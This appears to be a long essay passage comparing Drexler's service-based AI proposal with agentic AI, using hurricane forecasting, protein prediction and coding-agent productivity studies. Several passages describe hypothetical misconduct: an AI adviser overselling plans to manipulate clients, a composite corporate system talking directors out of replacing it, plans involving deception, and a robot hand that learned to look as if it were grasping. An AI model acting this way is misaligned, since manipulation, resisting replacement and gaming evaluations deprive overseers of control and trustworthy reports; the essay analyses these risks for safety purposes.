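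Drexler also expected somebody to build the broad kind of agent eventually unless others prevented it, because many people want to build AGI and advanced services would make it easier. He hoped that strong defensive services would exist by then. In a discussion of the report, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why there would be any delay. He argued that someone could create an agent almost immediately by connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out and linking both to the internet. The chance to take power before anyone else had prepared would give them enough reason to do it. Rohin Shah, who had written a summary of the report, suspected Drexler would answer that such an agent would not be much stronger than the services used to defend against it. Even then, the defenders would need to have those services running in time.

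### Keeping people involved without slowing the work

Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law implies that firms will remove people wherever they slow a process down. In chapter 24 of his report, Drexler distinguishes three kinds of human involvement. Participation means acting inside the process, so the machines may have to wait. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching, for example, information flows and resource use, and stepping in if something looks wrong. People can guide and monitor while the work continues. For example, an automated laboratory could test thousands of training methods overnight while its researchers slept, and in the morning they could decide what it should look for next.

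Drexler limits this argument to basic AI research, whose products, such as algorithms and training methods, don't affect the outside world until somebody builds an application with them. He expects many applications to need extensive human involvement, but leaves them outside the chapter's scope. Trading, management and war are applications, so in this chapter he doesn't answer Gwern's argument for the areas where the pressure is greatest. Monitoring that never delays anything also can't stop a harmful action that takes only a second.

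In a later chapter, Drexler discusses competition and concedes that anyone who refuses to use computers for decisions that depend on speed may lose. Computers already outperform people at launching defensive missiles and at high-frequency trading. Strategic decisions allow more time. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options", he writes, so leaders can take advice from these systems without giving up their authority. American nuclear strategy took decades to plan, yet allows for an immediate counterstrike. Leaders could likewise approve a strategy in advance and let machines carry out the urgent parts.

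Leaders who choose among options from an AI adviser keep little real control if the adviser has learned to push them towards a particular one. Suppose a client follows a piece of advice with probability *p*, the expected benefit is *v* if the client follows it, and ignored advice brings no benefit. Developers who train an adviser to produce results are in effect rewarding *p* × *v*. If plan A would earn $10 million but has a 40% chance of acceptance, it scores $4 million, and the adviser could raise the score to $9 million by overselling the plan until the chance reaches 90%. Drexler's solution is to reward *v* alone, the expected benefit *given* that the client accepts. Plan A then scores $10 million however the adviser presents it, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

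The calculation removes one incentive to manipulate, but the market incentive remains. Drexler accepts that if developers compete for customers, the most popular advisers may be the most seductive, just as false news stories often attract more readers than true ones.

### A chief executive made of parts

Carlsmith's automated chief executive is a good test of whether dividing up a job avoids building an agent. Suppose a bicycle manufacturer sets up Carlsmith's four systems and connects them with ordinary code, as follows.

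1. A proposer writes a thousand plans. One is to open a factory in Poland, and another is to buy the company's main supplier.
2. An earnings predictor estimates what the company would earn over ten years under each plan.
3. An approval predictor estimates how likely a panel of human judges would be to call each plan legal and ethical.
4. The code discards any plan with less than a 95% chance of approval, then picks the one with the highest predicted earnings.
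5. A divider splits that plan into tasks, such as drafting contracts and ordering steel, and sends them to other systems.
6. Results come in, the predictors receive the new figures, and the cycle starts again.

None of the four systems is pursuing the company's profit. Training rewarded the earnings predictor for accuracy, so correctly forecasting a loss counts for as much as correctly forecasting a gain. The approval predictor was also rewarded for accuracy. The divider would split up a ruinous plan in the same way as a profitable one. The proposer comes closest, because its training favoured plans with high predicted earnings. But it only writes text, and in this simple version its score is the same whether or not the company acts on the plan.

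The whole arrangement nevertheless fits Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning. The earnings predictor supplies a model that links actions to results, the code compares the options by a fixed standard, and the divider has the winning plan carried out. If the steel supplier goes bankrupt, the forecast for the current plan drops and a different plan wins, so the company keeps steering back towards high earnings, which is what Soares means by wanting. If the forecasts are accurate, the arrangement also has strategic awareness, because earnings over ten years depend on things like market power and political influence.

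It could even resist being replaced, although no component has any stake in staying switched on. Suppose the directors are thinking of going back to a human chief executive, and the predictor has learned that companies earn less after doing so. A plan that includes talking the directors out of the change would score higher, and the approval predictor might not flag it as illegal or unethical. Shah and Wei Dai reached the same point when discussing Shah's claim that a service that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, joined to a service that executes plans, would have no tendency to seek power. Wei Dai replied that the plan for curing cancer might itself involve deceiving anyone who stood in the way. Shah conceded this but still felt that power-seeking in a plan would be easier to deal with than power-seeking in the planner, though he said he couldn't really explain why.

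Carlsmith stresses that the designers in this case automated planning on purpose. Drexler also worried that people might deliberately build open-ended "money-maximizers", which he thought would present particularly difficult problems.

Whether a composite of non-agentic parts is an agent depends on how the parts are connected. The bicycle company's system is an agent because it selects every plan by one standard and then acts on its choice. Drexler describes an engineering service with much the same machinery. It discusses with people what they want to build, then generates, simulates and scores designs, but people decide whether to build them. This makes it close to Karnofsky's tool AI. If the service built whatever scored best, with no people involved, it would be most of the way to being an agent. A collection of translation, mapping and design services used by thousands of unrelated customers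 is not an agent, because no common standard determines what all the services do together.

### What separation still gains

An agent made of parts can still be easier to control than an agent made in one piece. The bicycle company's plan is written down before anyone acts on it, so a person or another program can read it and stop it. In a single neural network, the plan might exist only as numbers that nobody can interpret. The company can test its approval predictor separately, on plans designed to fool it, and replace it without retraining anything else. Drexler points out that this test is easier to trust if the component has no goals of its own and so no reason to deceive the testers. The company can also limit what information each part receives, for example by not giving the ten-year strategy to the system that orders steel.

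Drexler later developed this side of the proposal in *The Open Agency Model*. Some AI models produce a variety of proposals, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the tasks that survive this criticism. In travel planning, one of his everyday examples, the only action the system has to take is making the reservations. The design still includes agents, but it gives each a small job and makes the choice of plan visible to people.

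The checks can still fail. Suppose the approval predictor wrongly passes one unacceptable plan in a thousand. If the proposer writes a million unacceptable plans, about a thousand will get through, and the code then picks whichever surviving plan is expected to make the most money. Fraud can be very profitable, so the code may well pick one of the unacceptable plans. Carlsmith gives a real example of the same problem. People rated a simulated robot hand on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to look as if it were grasping. A human reviewer would catch some bad plans but would also slow the company down.

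Having many parts does not make an organisation easy to redirect. In a comment on *The Open Agency Model*, a reader pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many components, yet their goals can be notoriously hard to change. The reader advised examining each design in detail instead of assuming that an open structure makes its goals adjustable.

### Whether one learner beats many services

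Buyers will give up these safeguards if a single integrated system does much better work. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the proposal with Drexler several times, argued in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that services would stay ahead of such systems.

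One of Ngo's reasons was that many tasks are hard to split between services. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. An AI system might still have internal modules, but training would probably find better divisions than people could specify, and people might not understand those divisions. Ngo also observed that humans use mostly the same mental abilities for all their tasks. If different services need the same abilities, it will be more efficient to build those abilities once, in a system that can pick up new tasks quickly.

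Carlsmith gives an everyday version of this argument. People carry a phone instead of a separate torch, camera and microphone, even though the best specialised devices are better. A company may likewise prefer one assistant to separate systems for email, scheduling and travel, because somebody has to coordinate the separate systems. Ngo thought the system that coordinates the services in CAIS could be the dangerous part, because it would need broad knowledge of the world and superhuman planning to run long projects, and it could use all the other services.

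Drexler replied to similar objections in emails that Shah published in part. He thought a single agent looks simpler only because its mechanisms are hidden. In his view, whatever allows skills to work together inside an agent should also work between services. Services can exchange learned representations as well as words, and developers can train them jointly on tasks they often share. He also expected most skills, such as organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, to need few direct connections with each other.

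Shah wasn't persuaded, because researchers in computer vision, language processing and robotics had got large improvements by replacing systems of hand-designed parts with one network trained on the whole task. Two years later he argued more carefully that a structured system usually does better when data and computing power are limited, and that the harder the task, the longer this remains true. As resources grow, integrated systems take over tasks that once needed structure, while people build new structured systems to attempt harder ones. On this view, Drexler was describing the systems that handle the hardest tasks AI can do at any given time.

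Ngo and Drexler disagreed most sharply over who would run companies and armies. Ngo argued that once one AI system gives advice and another carries out decisions at least as well as a chief executive could, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems would merge into one that makes decisions and acts, possibly with a goal like "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and, by Ngo's account, considered it more relevant than other threats. Yet in his own report, Drexler predicts that senior people will keep their authority unless someone forces them out. Those already in charge will probably try to keep it, but a new company without a human chief executive could compete with them, and if it did better, their shareholders or generals might decide to replace them.

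Alexander raised a related doubt about military planning. There are few examples of defending a country against nuclear attack, so a system couldn't learn the job from records and would need something like common sense. Drexler accepted that such work might require broad models of the world and the ability to learn on the spot, but maintained that a system could have both without being an agent. That may be true, but such a system would lose much of the safety that came from keeping services narrow.

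### The forecast compared with 2026

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler reviewed his report and noted what language models had changed. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but one general technology could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He admitted that this significantly weakened his claim that general agents would be more complicated to build than services, but he didn't think it settled the matter. General agents also seemed easier to achieve than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents would be more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused ones.

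By 2026 the commercial side of Drexler's forecast had held up well. AI companies sell access to their models as a service, and customers can use that access to build agents, among other things. In January 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headlined issue 441 of his newsletter *Import AI* "My agents are working. Are yours?" In that issue he credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a set of improving services and not as "some inscrutable independent agent".

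Drexler was also right that AI could speed up its own development through ordinary research. By 2023, developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models. And he was right that systems could acquire broad knowledge before anyone set them to pursue goals, as Barak's forklift comparison illustrates.

The prediction that each service would be narrow turned out to be wrong. Alexander had explained in 2019 that nobody could ask a service for running presidential campaigns to design a rocket, any more than they could ask Photoshop to run a spreadsheet. Customers now make both requests to the same model. Many products built on these models are agents, and some work in teams. A team with a coordinator, several workers and a critic looks much like Drexler's diagrams, but every member may be able to plan, and all of them may be copies of one model. Using copies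 weakens the independent checking he relied on, because a critic may miss the same errors as the system it reviews. In 2023 Drexler suggested varying the models through different training and instructions, which should help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

Drexler still defends the central idea. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on his site AI Prospects, he calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity" and argues that structured workflows can direct superhuman abilities without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. The agents on sale in 2026 don't refute this claim, since most work on a task a customer has set and stop when it is done. But their popularity is evidence against the hope that customers would be content with services that don't plan.

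## Forecasting hurricanes without an agent

AI that doesn't plan has proved useful to expert hurricane forecasters. The US National Hurricane Center, which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, began using AI weather models in June 2025. In its first season, one from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of storms better than any other single model and, over most forecast periods, better than the Center's own experts.

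### From past weather to a thousand tracks

DeepMind's paper on the model, *Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*, appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. The company trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of data about the global atmosphere and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms, according to Google DeepMind's summary of the paper, *WeatherNext* (2026). Large-scale winds steer a hurricane, while processes near its core determine its strength. Forecasters had therefore relied on coarse global models for a storm's track and on detailed local ones for its strength. DeepMind's model predicts both, along with how far the strong winds extend.

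DeepMind's model starts from two snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart. Each gives quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at points about 28 kilometres apart, at the surface and at 13 levels above it. The model uses these to predict the weather six hours later. It then treats its prediction as the newest snapshot and predicts the next six hours. After 60 rounds it has a 15-day forecast. The whole forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. A conventional model needs a supercomputer because it solves the equations that govern the motion and heat of the air. DeepMind's model instead relies on patterns it learned from past weather.

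Forecasters also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, because measurements of the atmosphere are incomplete and small differences can grow. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes how the underlying method produces a range of forecasts. At every step, the model receives the weather and 32 random numbers, and different numbers lead to different predictions. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, which helps keep each forecast coherent, so that the winds over Cuba fit the pressure over Florida. The team also trained four networks separately and takes an equal share of the forecasts from each, because they make different mistakes. DeepMind produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If 150 of the 1,000 tracks pass over a port, the estimated chance of a hit is 15%.

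In training, a network makes two forecasts from the same past weather, and a program compares them with what happened next. For a single quantity at a single place, such as wind speed, the penalty is

½(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|) − ½|*x*₁ − *x*₂|

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the forecasts and *y* is the real value. This works out to zero if the real value lies between the two forecasts, and otherwise to its distance from the nearer one. If the forecasts are 20 and 30 metres per second, a real wind of 24 costs nothing and a real wind of 33 costs 3. A network that gives the same figure twice pays for its whole error. Scattering the forecasts widely doesn't help either, because the network draws them independently and both will often land far out on the same side. The lowest average penalty goes to a network whose forecasts vary exactly as much as the real outcomes do.

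The forecasting model works through many steps, but none of them is an action. It represents the atmosphere in great detail, but it does not compare options or rank some futures as better than others. A forecast that a storm will hit Miami scores well if the storm hits Miami. The model therefore does not meet Carlsmith's test for agentic planning, and strategic awareness would serve no purpose in it.

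### How good the forecasts are

DeepMind tested the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier leading models. Ferran Alet, who leads the work on cyclones, says forecasters used to gain about one day of accuracy per decade (Hunt, 2026, in *Ask a Scientist*).

Those are the developer's own figures, on storms that were already over. The Center scores live forecasts, by measuring the distance between the predicted position of a storm's centre and its position in the Center's final record. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, give these average track errors, in nautical miles:

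| Region and range | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 102.7 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 174.5 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 52.6 | 45.3 | 71.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 111.9 | 87.3 | 136.1 |

At three days, DeepMind's forecast errors were 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. At five days, they were 22% smaller in the eastern Pacific but 3% larger in the Atlantic, though these figures come from only 49 eastern Pacific forecasts and 59 Atlantic ones. In predicting storm strength, the model roughly matched the official forecasts in the Atlantic and did worse at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

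The model's lead in forecasting storm tracks grew in 2026. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reported that up to September 6 its track errors were as much as 30% lower than those of the official forecasts at five days, while its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. Most of that evidence probably comes from the Pacific. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific, and no Atlantic storm became a hurricane until October.

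That storm, Isaias, was a good test of the model in the Atlantic. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The Center's blend of several models was better at predicting the storm's strength.

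Some of the people scoring the forecasts also helped write the *Nature* paper, including James Franklin, the former Center official who supplied Lowry's figures. They have little room for favouritism, though, because they are measuring the distance between two points on a map.

### Why prediction is enough here

DeepMind could train its model on about 50 years of weather data, recorded everywhere on Earth several times a day. Few other tasks have a record like this. Weather agencies built it by combining measurements with physics-based models, and similar systems still supply the two snapshots of the weather that start each forecast. The AI model therefore replaces one stage of forecasting and depends on the older methods for the rest.

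A large record doesn't help forecasters predict something it leaves out. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025, but Lowry calls its forecasts of strength "absolutely atrocious", worse than assuming typical behaviour for a storm. The model's developers have since written a correction that cut those errors to about a third of their previous size in tests. DeepMind's model avoided the problem, probably in part because DeepMind used expert records of individual storms.

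Forecasters also want to know the same thing every six hours, which is where the storm will go and how strong it will be, so developers can put all their effort into predicting that. A chief executive, by contrast, has to work out which questions to ask. Developers can quickly find out whether a predictor is any good, because the storm's actual path and strength are known within days and nobody disputes them. Quick, objective scoring isn't unique to prediction, since a computer can also check a mathematical proof.

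Finally, a forecast has almost no effect on the weather. A prediction that a bank will fail may cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money, but publishing a hurricane's predicted track doesn't change its course. Past weather therefore remains a fair guide to future weather after people start relying on the model. The model also couldn't improve its score by influencing people, even if it were able to try.

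These conditions make hurricane forecasting hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Gwern's claim about learning. DeepMind's model learned from a fixed collection of data, without running any experiments, and became the best of its kind. The same conditions also limit how far the example extends, because much valuable work has sparse records or no agreed score. A general-purpose predictor, such as the proposed Scientist AI, would lack some of these advantages.

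The predictor is also cheaper. Google has released its code and trained weights, so a weather service can run it without paying to develop its own model.

### From the forecast to the evacuation order

The Center's specialists blend DeepMind's track with those of other models and check them against live readings from aircraft and satellites. Dan Brown, the Center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but at first its track shifted far more between forecasts than the official one did. Because officials can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours, the specialists adjust their forecast gradually and accept some loss of accuracy.

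In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted hurricane tracks more accurately than the official forecast at most ranges. This contradicts Hogsett's claim, in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, that the official forecast beats every individual model. Specialists now seem to contribute more to the consistency of track forecasts than to their accuracy, and a simple program could provide some of that consistency by averaging successive forecasts. There is real pressure to automate this part of the job, but the automation wouldn't need to be an agent.

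Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, showed how well people and a predictor can work together. Melissa looked weak at first, but DeepMind's model predicted with high confidence that it would strengthen rapidly. This helped the Center warn of a Category 5 storm, the most severe kind. Four days before landfall, the Center forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and according to NOAA its predicted track was off by only 11 nautical miles. Alet says the extra warning gave the Jamaican authorities time for life-saving preparations.

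Once the forecast exists, some decisions need only arithmetic, and a fixed rule can make them without planning. Suppose that closing a port costs *C*, that closing it prevents a loss of *L* if the storm hits, and that the chance of a hit is *p*. Closing the port is worthwhile on average if *pL* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*L*. If closure costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $10 million, the port should close whenever the chance exceeds 10%. Alet and colleagues used this kind of calculation to measure the value of a forecast, and found that their method improved on DeepMind's previous model most clearly where preparing is cheap compared with the possible loss.

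An evacuation is harder than a forecast because officials have to decide who should leave, when and by which roads, and whether to wait six hours for a better forecast. A false alarm may also make residents less willing to leave next time. An agent could help by comparing schedules for buses and shelters and revising them as the storm changes course. Most of that would take planning but no strategic awareness, much like planning delivery routes. Persuading reluctant residents, or deciding which county gets the buses, would take a better understanding of people and authority.

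But an agent would also need something to learn from, and evacuation decisions lack the conditions that favoured the predictor. Large evacuations are rare, and people disagree about how to judge them. If a town evacuates and the storm misses it, some will call the order prudent and others will call it wasteful.

Gwern's argument from Amdahl's law also has little force here. The Center publishes each forecast three hours after the time of its starting data, so removing the forecasters could save at most three hours, while DeepMind's better predictions gained about 24 hours.

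An agent might add more by deciding what to measure. Cangialosi and colleagues found that track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal warnings were in effect, which they attribute to extra measurements, such as those from aircraft flying into the storm. A system could choose its own data, as Gwern recommends, by sending aircraft wherever a reading would most reduce the uncertainty. It could do this with a model of storms and flight times.

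In October 2025, Google described an agent, built on its Gemini language model, that answers questions such as which communities an approaching hurricane threatens most. The agent breaks each question into steps, consults forecasts, maps and population data, and combines the results. It plans its own research, but it is still tool AI, because officials decide what to do with the answer.

### Protein structures, and predictors as instruments

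The same conditions held for a problem in biology that researchers had worked on for half a century. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on a public archive of about 170,000 known structures to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of molecules in its chain. In a 2020 competition to predict unpublished structures, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Like the hurricane model, AlphaFold performs a fixed task, and its output has no effect on the thing it predicts.

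A biologist usually wants a protein's structure for a further purpose, such as designing a drug, and someone has to choose which protein to study, what to change and what to test. Agents have begun to make some of these choices. In 2025 Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford University described a "Virtual Lab", in which a team of language-model agents, guided by a human researcher, designed small antibody fragments against new variants of the coronavirus. The agents chose to combine several existing programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and produced 92 designs. People then made and tested the designs, and two showed promising binding to the newer variants.

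The agents in that project used AlphaFold as a tool. It couldn't have replaced them, because it couldn't have chosen what to design, and more accurate predictions would have made the agents more useful. A good predictor can therefore make an agent unnecessary for one task and more useful for another.

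## Programming, from autocomplete to autonomous agents

Unlike hurricane forecasters, who had no agent available, programmers have been able to choose between agents and non-agentic tools, because companies have sold both for much of the same work. Public software projects also keep dated records of the work done on them, which researchers have used to estimate what each kind of tool adds.

### Three generations of tools

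GitHub Copilot, the first popular AI programming tool, launched in June 2022 as a form of autocomplete. As a programmer types, a language model predicts the next few lines, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. The model doesn't help decide what to build or check that the code works.

By early 2025, companies were selling agents that work beside the programmer, such as Cursor and Claude Code. The programmer describes a task in ordinary language, watches the agent edit and test the code, approves its changes, and can step in.

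In May 2025, GitHub and OpenAI released agents that work alone until a task is done. A programmer can assign a bug report to GitHub's agent as they would to a colleague. The agent does the work in the cloud and submits the result for approval. OpenAI's Codex works similarly. Many products now let the programmer either supervise the agent as it works or leave it alone, so the difference between the two kinds of agent is often just how closely the programmer watches.

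Coding agents need to plan, but most of their work requires little strategic awareness, because an agent can fix a bug if it understands the project's files and tests.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company All Hands AI compared Copilot with All Hands AI's own agent, OpenHands, in an experiment summarised in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* Twenty experienced Copilot users who were new to agents tried realistic tasks with both tools. They completed 60% of the tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent about 12 minutes of their own time with OpenHands and 25 with Copilot, though the total time, including waiting for the agent, was about the same. However, 55% felt they understood the agent's changes less well, and 60% still preferred Copilot for everyday work.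 The experiment was small and one of its sponsors sells OpenHands, but participants finished some tasks with the agent that nobody completed with Copilot.

### How much of the gain reaches users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering more than 100,000 developers. It comb ​ines public records from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used Copilot. It measures several stages of the work, including commits (saved bundles of related changes), pull requests (requests for others to inspect changes and merge them into the project's main version) and releases (numbered versions packaged for users).

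People often take up a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They went back a year because developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately. To check the method, they applied it to a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect. They also applied it to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a 23% rise in commits, which they treat as an upper limit on the error from busy periods. Their estimate for autocomplete, a 36% rise in commits, is fairly close to the result of randomised trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) found that autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by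 26% among 4,867 developers at three companies.

The table gives the increase that Demirer and colleagues attribute to each generation by itself, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents beside the programmer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

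The cumulative rise in commits is about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once programmers also use agents that work alongside them, and 180% once they add agents that work alone. The cumulative rise in releases is only about 30%.

The commit figures average each person's percentage gain, so they can overstate the growth in total commits. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code and close to zero for GitHub's agent and Codex, perhaps because Claude Code attracted more skilled programmers.

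Some of the difference between 36% and 109% is probably also due to better language models rather than planning. The autocomplete figures come from 2022 and the agent figures from 2025, when the underlying models were much better. Claude Code had been an agent all along, but the gain among its early users rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Researchers can separate the two effects more cleanly by comparing an agent with a fixed workflow, such as Agentless, that uses the same model.

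Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people use the extra software. Apple's App Store gained roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps together drew no more ratings in their first three months than earlier months' new apps had. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new apps didn't rise in any of the marketplaces they studied. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have attention to spare for them. These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, and cover little more than a year of agent use.

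### Why the studies disagree

Agents may add less for programmers who already use AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted agents with similar projects that had not, separating adopters that were new to AI from those that already used AI code editors. In the 401 projects new to AI, agents raised commits by 36%. In the 117 that already used AI editors, agents raised commits by 3% on average, and an early increase had turned into a decline by the sixth month. Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

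Most of the benefit may come from having any AI at all, but the 3% estimate is too imprecise to be sure, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 14% fall to a 23% rise. The AI editors included Cursor, which had its own agent by November 2024, so some projects may have been adding a second agent. In the projects with AI editors, complexity was already higher two months before the first recorded agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

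An earlier study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), followed 806 open-source projects that adopted the editor and found that its speed gains faded. In the first month, projects added three to five times as much code as usual, but the gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity rose by 41% and stayed high, and the analysis suggests that this slowed later work. A count of commits soon after adoption would not show the added complexity or its effect on later work.

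Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found a larger gain at companies that already used Cursor. After Cursor made its agent the default, these companies merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that weren't using Cursor, and were no more likely to revert (undo) the changes. This account comes from Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, published by Cursor, which has an interest in the result. Because these companies already had Cursor's earlier features, the 39% is fairly close to the agent's own effect, although it would also include the effect of any other improvement to Cursor in those months.

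The best-known negative result comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI can do. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the newcomers, though neither result rules out zero effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because many enthusiastic users refused to do half their work without AI,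 and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do unaided.

Both trials compared working with AI to working without it, so they don't show what an agent adds to autocomplete. They do show that programmers can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Such mistakes matter less to the argument about incentives than they might seem to, because companies buy and build what they believe is useful.

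### The bottleneck in numbers

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap between code and releases by treating software production as a series of stages. At each stage, people combine what the previous stage produced with work of their own, such as reviewing changes and fitting them together. Suppose AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* while people do the same amount of work as before. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

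*G* = [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *θ* measures how much the stage depends on incoming material as opposed to human work. If *θ* is 0.5, a 1% increase in incoming code raises output by about 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is high, plenty of code can make up for a shortage of reviewers. If *σ* is close to zero, the stage needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a car factory needs one body for each engine.

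Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. For illustration, suppose the two inputs have equal weights, so *θ* is 0.5, and AI doubles the amount of code. Then

*G* = (0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Twice as much code therefore yields only 21% more finished work. If the amount of code grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and *G* approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so even unlimited AI output raises finished work by only about 26%.

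The weight that best fits their data is 0.75, which gives gains of 43% and 59% for a single stage. But there are five such stages between lines of code and releases, and the gain shrinks at each one. With the fitted values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Autocomplete's measured gain of 10% is roughly at that limit. Agents working beside the programmer raised releases by 20%, which is more than faster writing alone could produce in the model. They must also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. If so, agents are more useful largely because they do more of the job.

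The model is rough, and Demirer and colleagues describe the exercise as suggestive. They fitted both values to the autocomplete results and assumed the values were the same at every stage. The formula also keeps human effort fixed at each stage, but a company could move some programmers from writing code to reviewing it.

### Less useful agents, or fewer reviewers

These results could mean that agents are less valuable than they look. A company whose programmers produce eight times as much code may get only a fifth more releases, and those releases may not attract more users. Autocomplete, which does no planning, increases releases by about half as much. If this lasts, the incentive to build agents for programming is weaker than the figures for code and commits suggest.

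The other reading is that companies have a strong reason to remove the people whose reviewing limits what the agents can contribute. In the equal-weights example, a company that has doubled its code produces 21% more than before. Unlimited further code would raise its output by only another 4%. Doubling its review capacity instead would raise output by another 65%, to twice the original level. Gwern makes a similar argument from Amdahl's law.

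The first reading describes agents in companies that still rely on human reviewers, and the second describes what those companies might do next. An automated reviewer doesn't have to be an agent, since a predictor could estimate whether a change will break something. But once no person checks the code before it goes into use, the coding system is no longer tool AI, whatever kind of program checks it.

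In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the firm's developers and found that the firm came close to the target in the tenth month. By then, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests, and the load on each reviewer had doubled. Within months of the order, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm did not have to revert changes more often, so it had little commercial reason to bring the human reviewers back. It was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may move more slowly.

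### Code merged without human review

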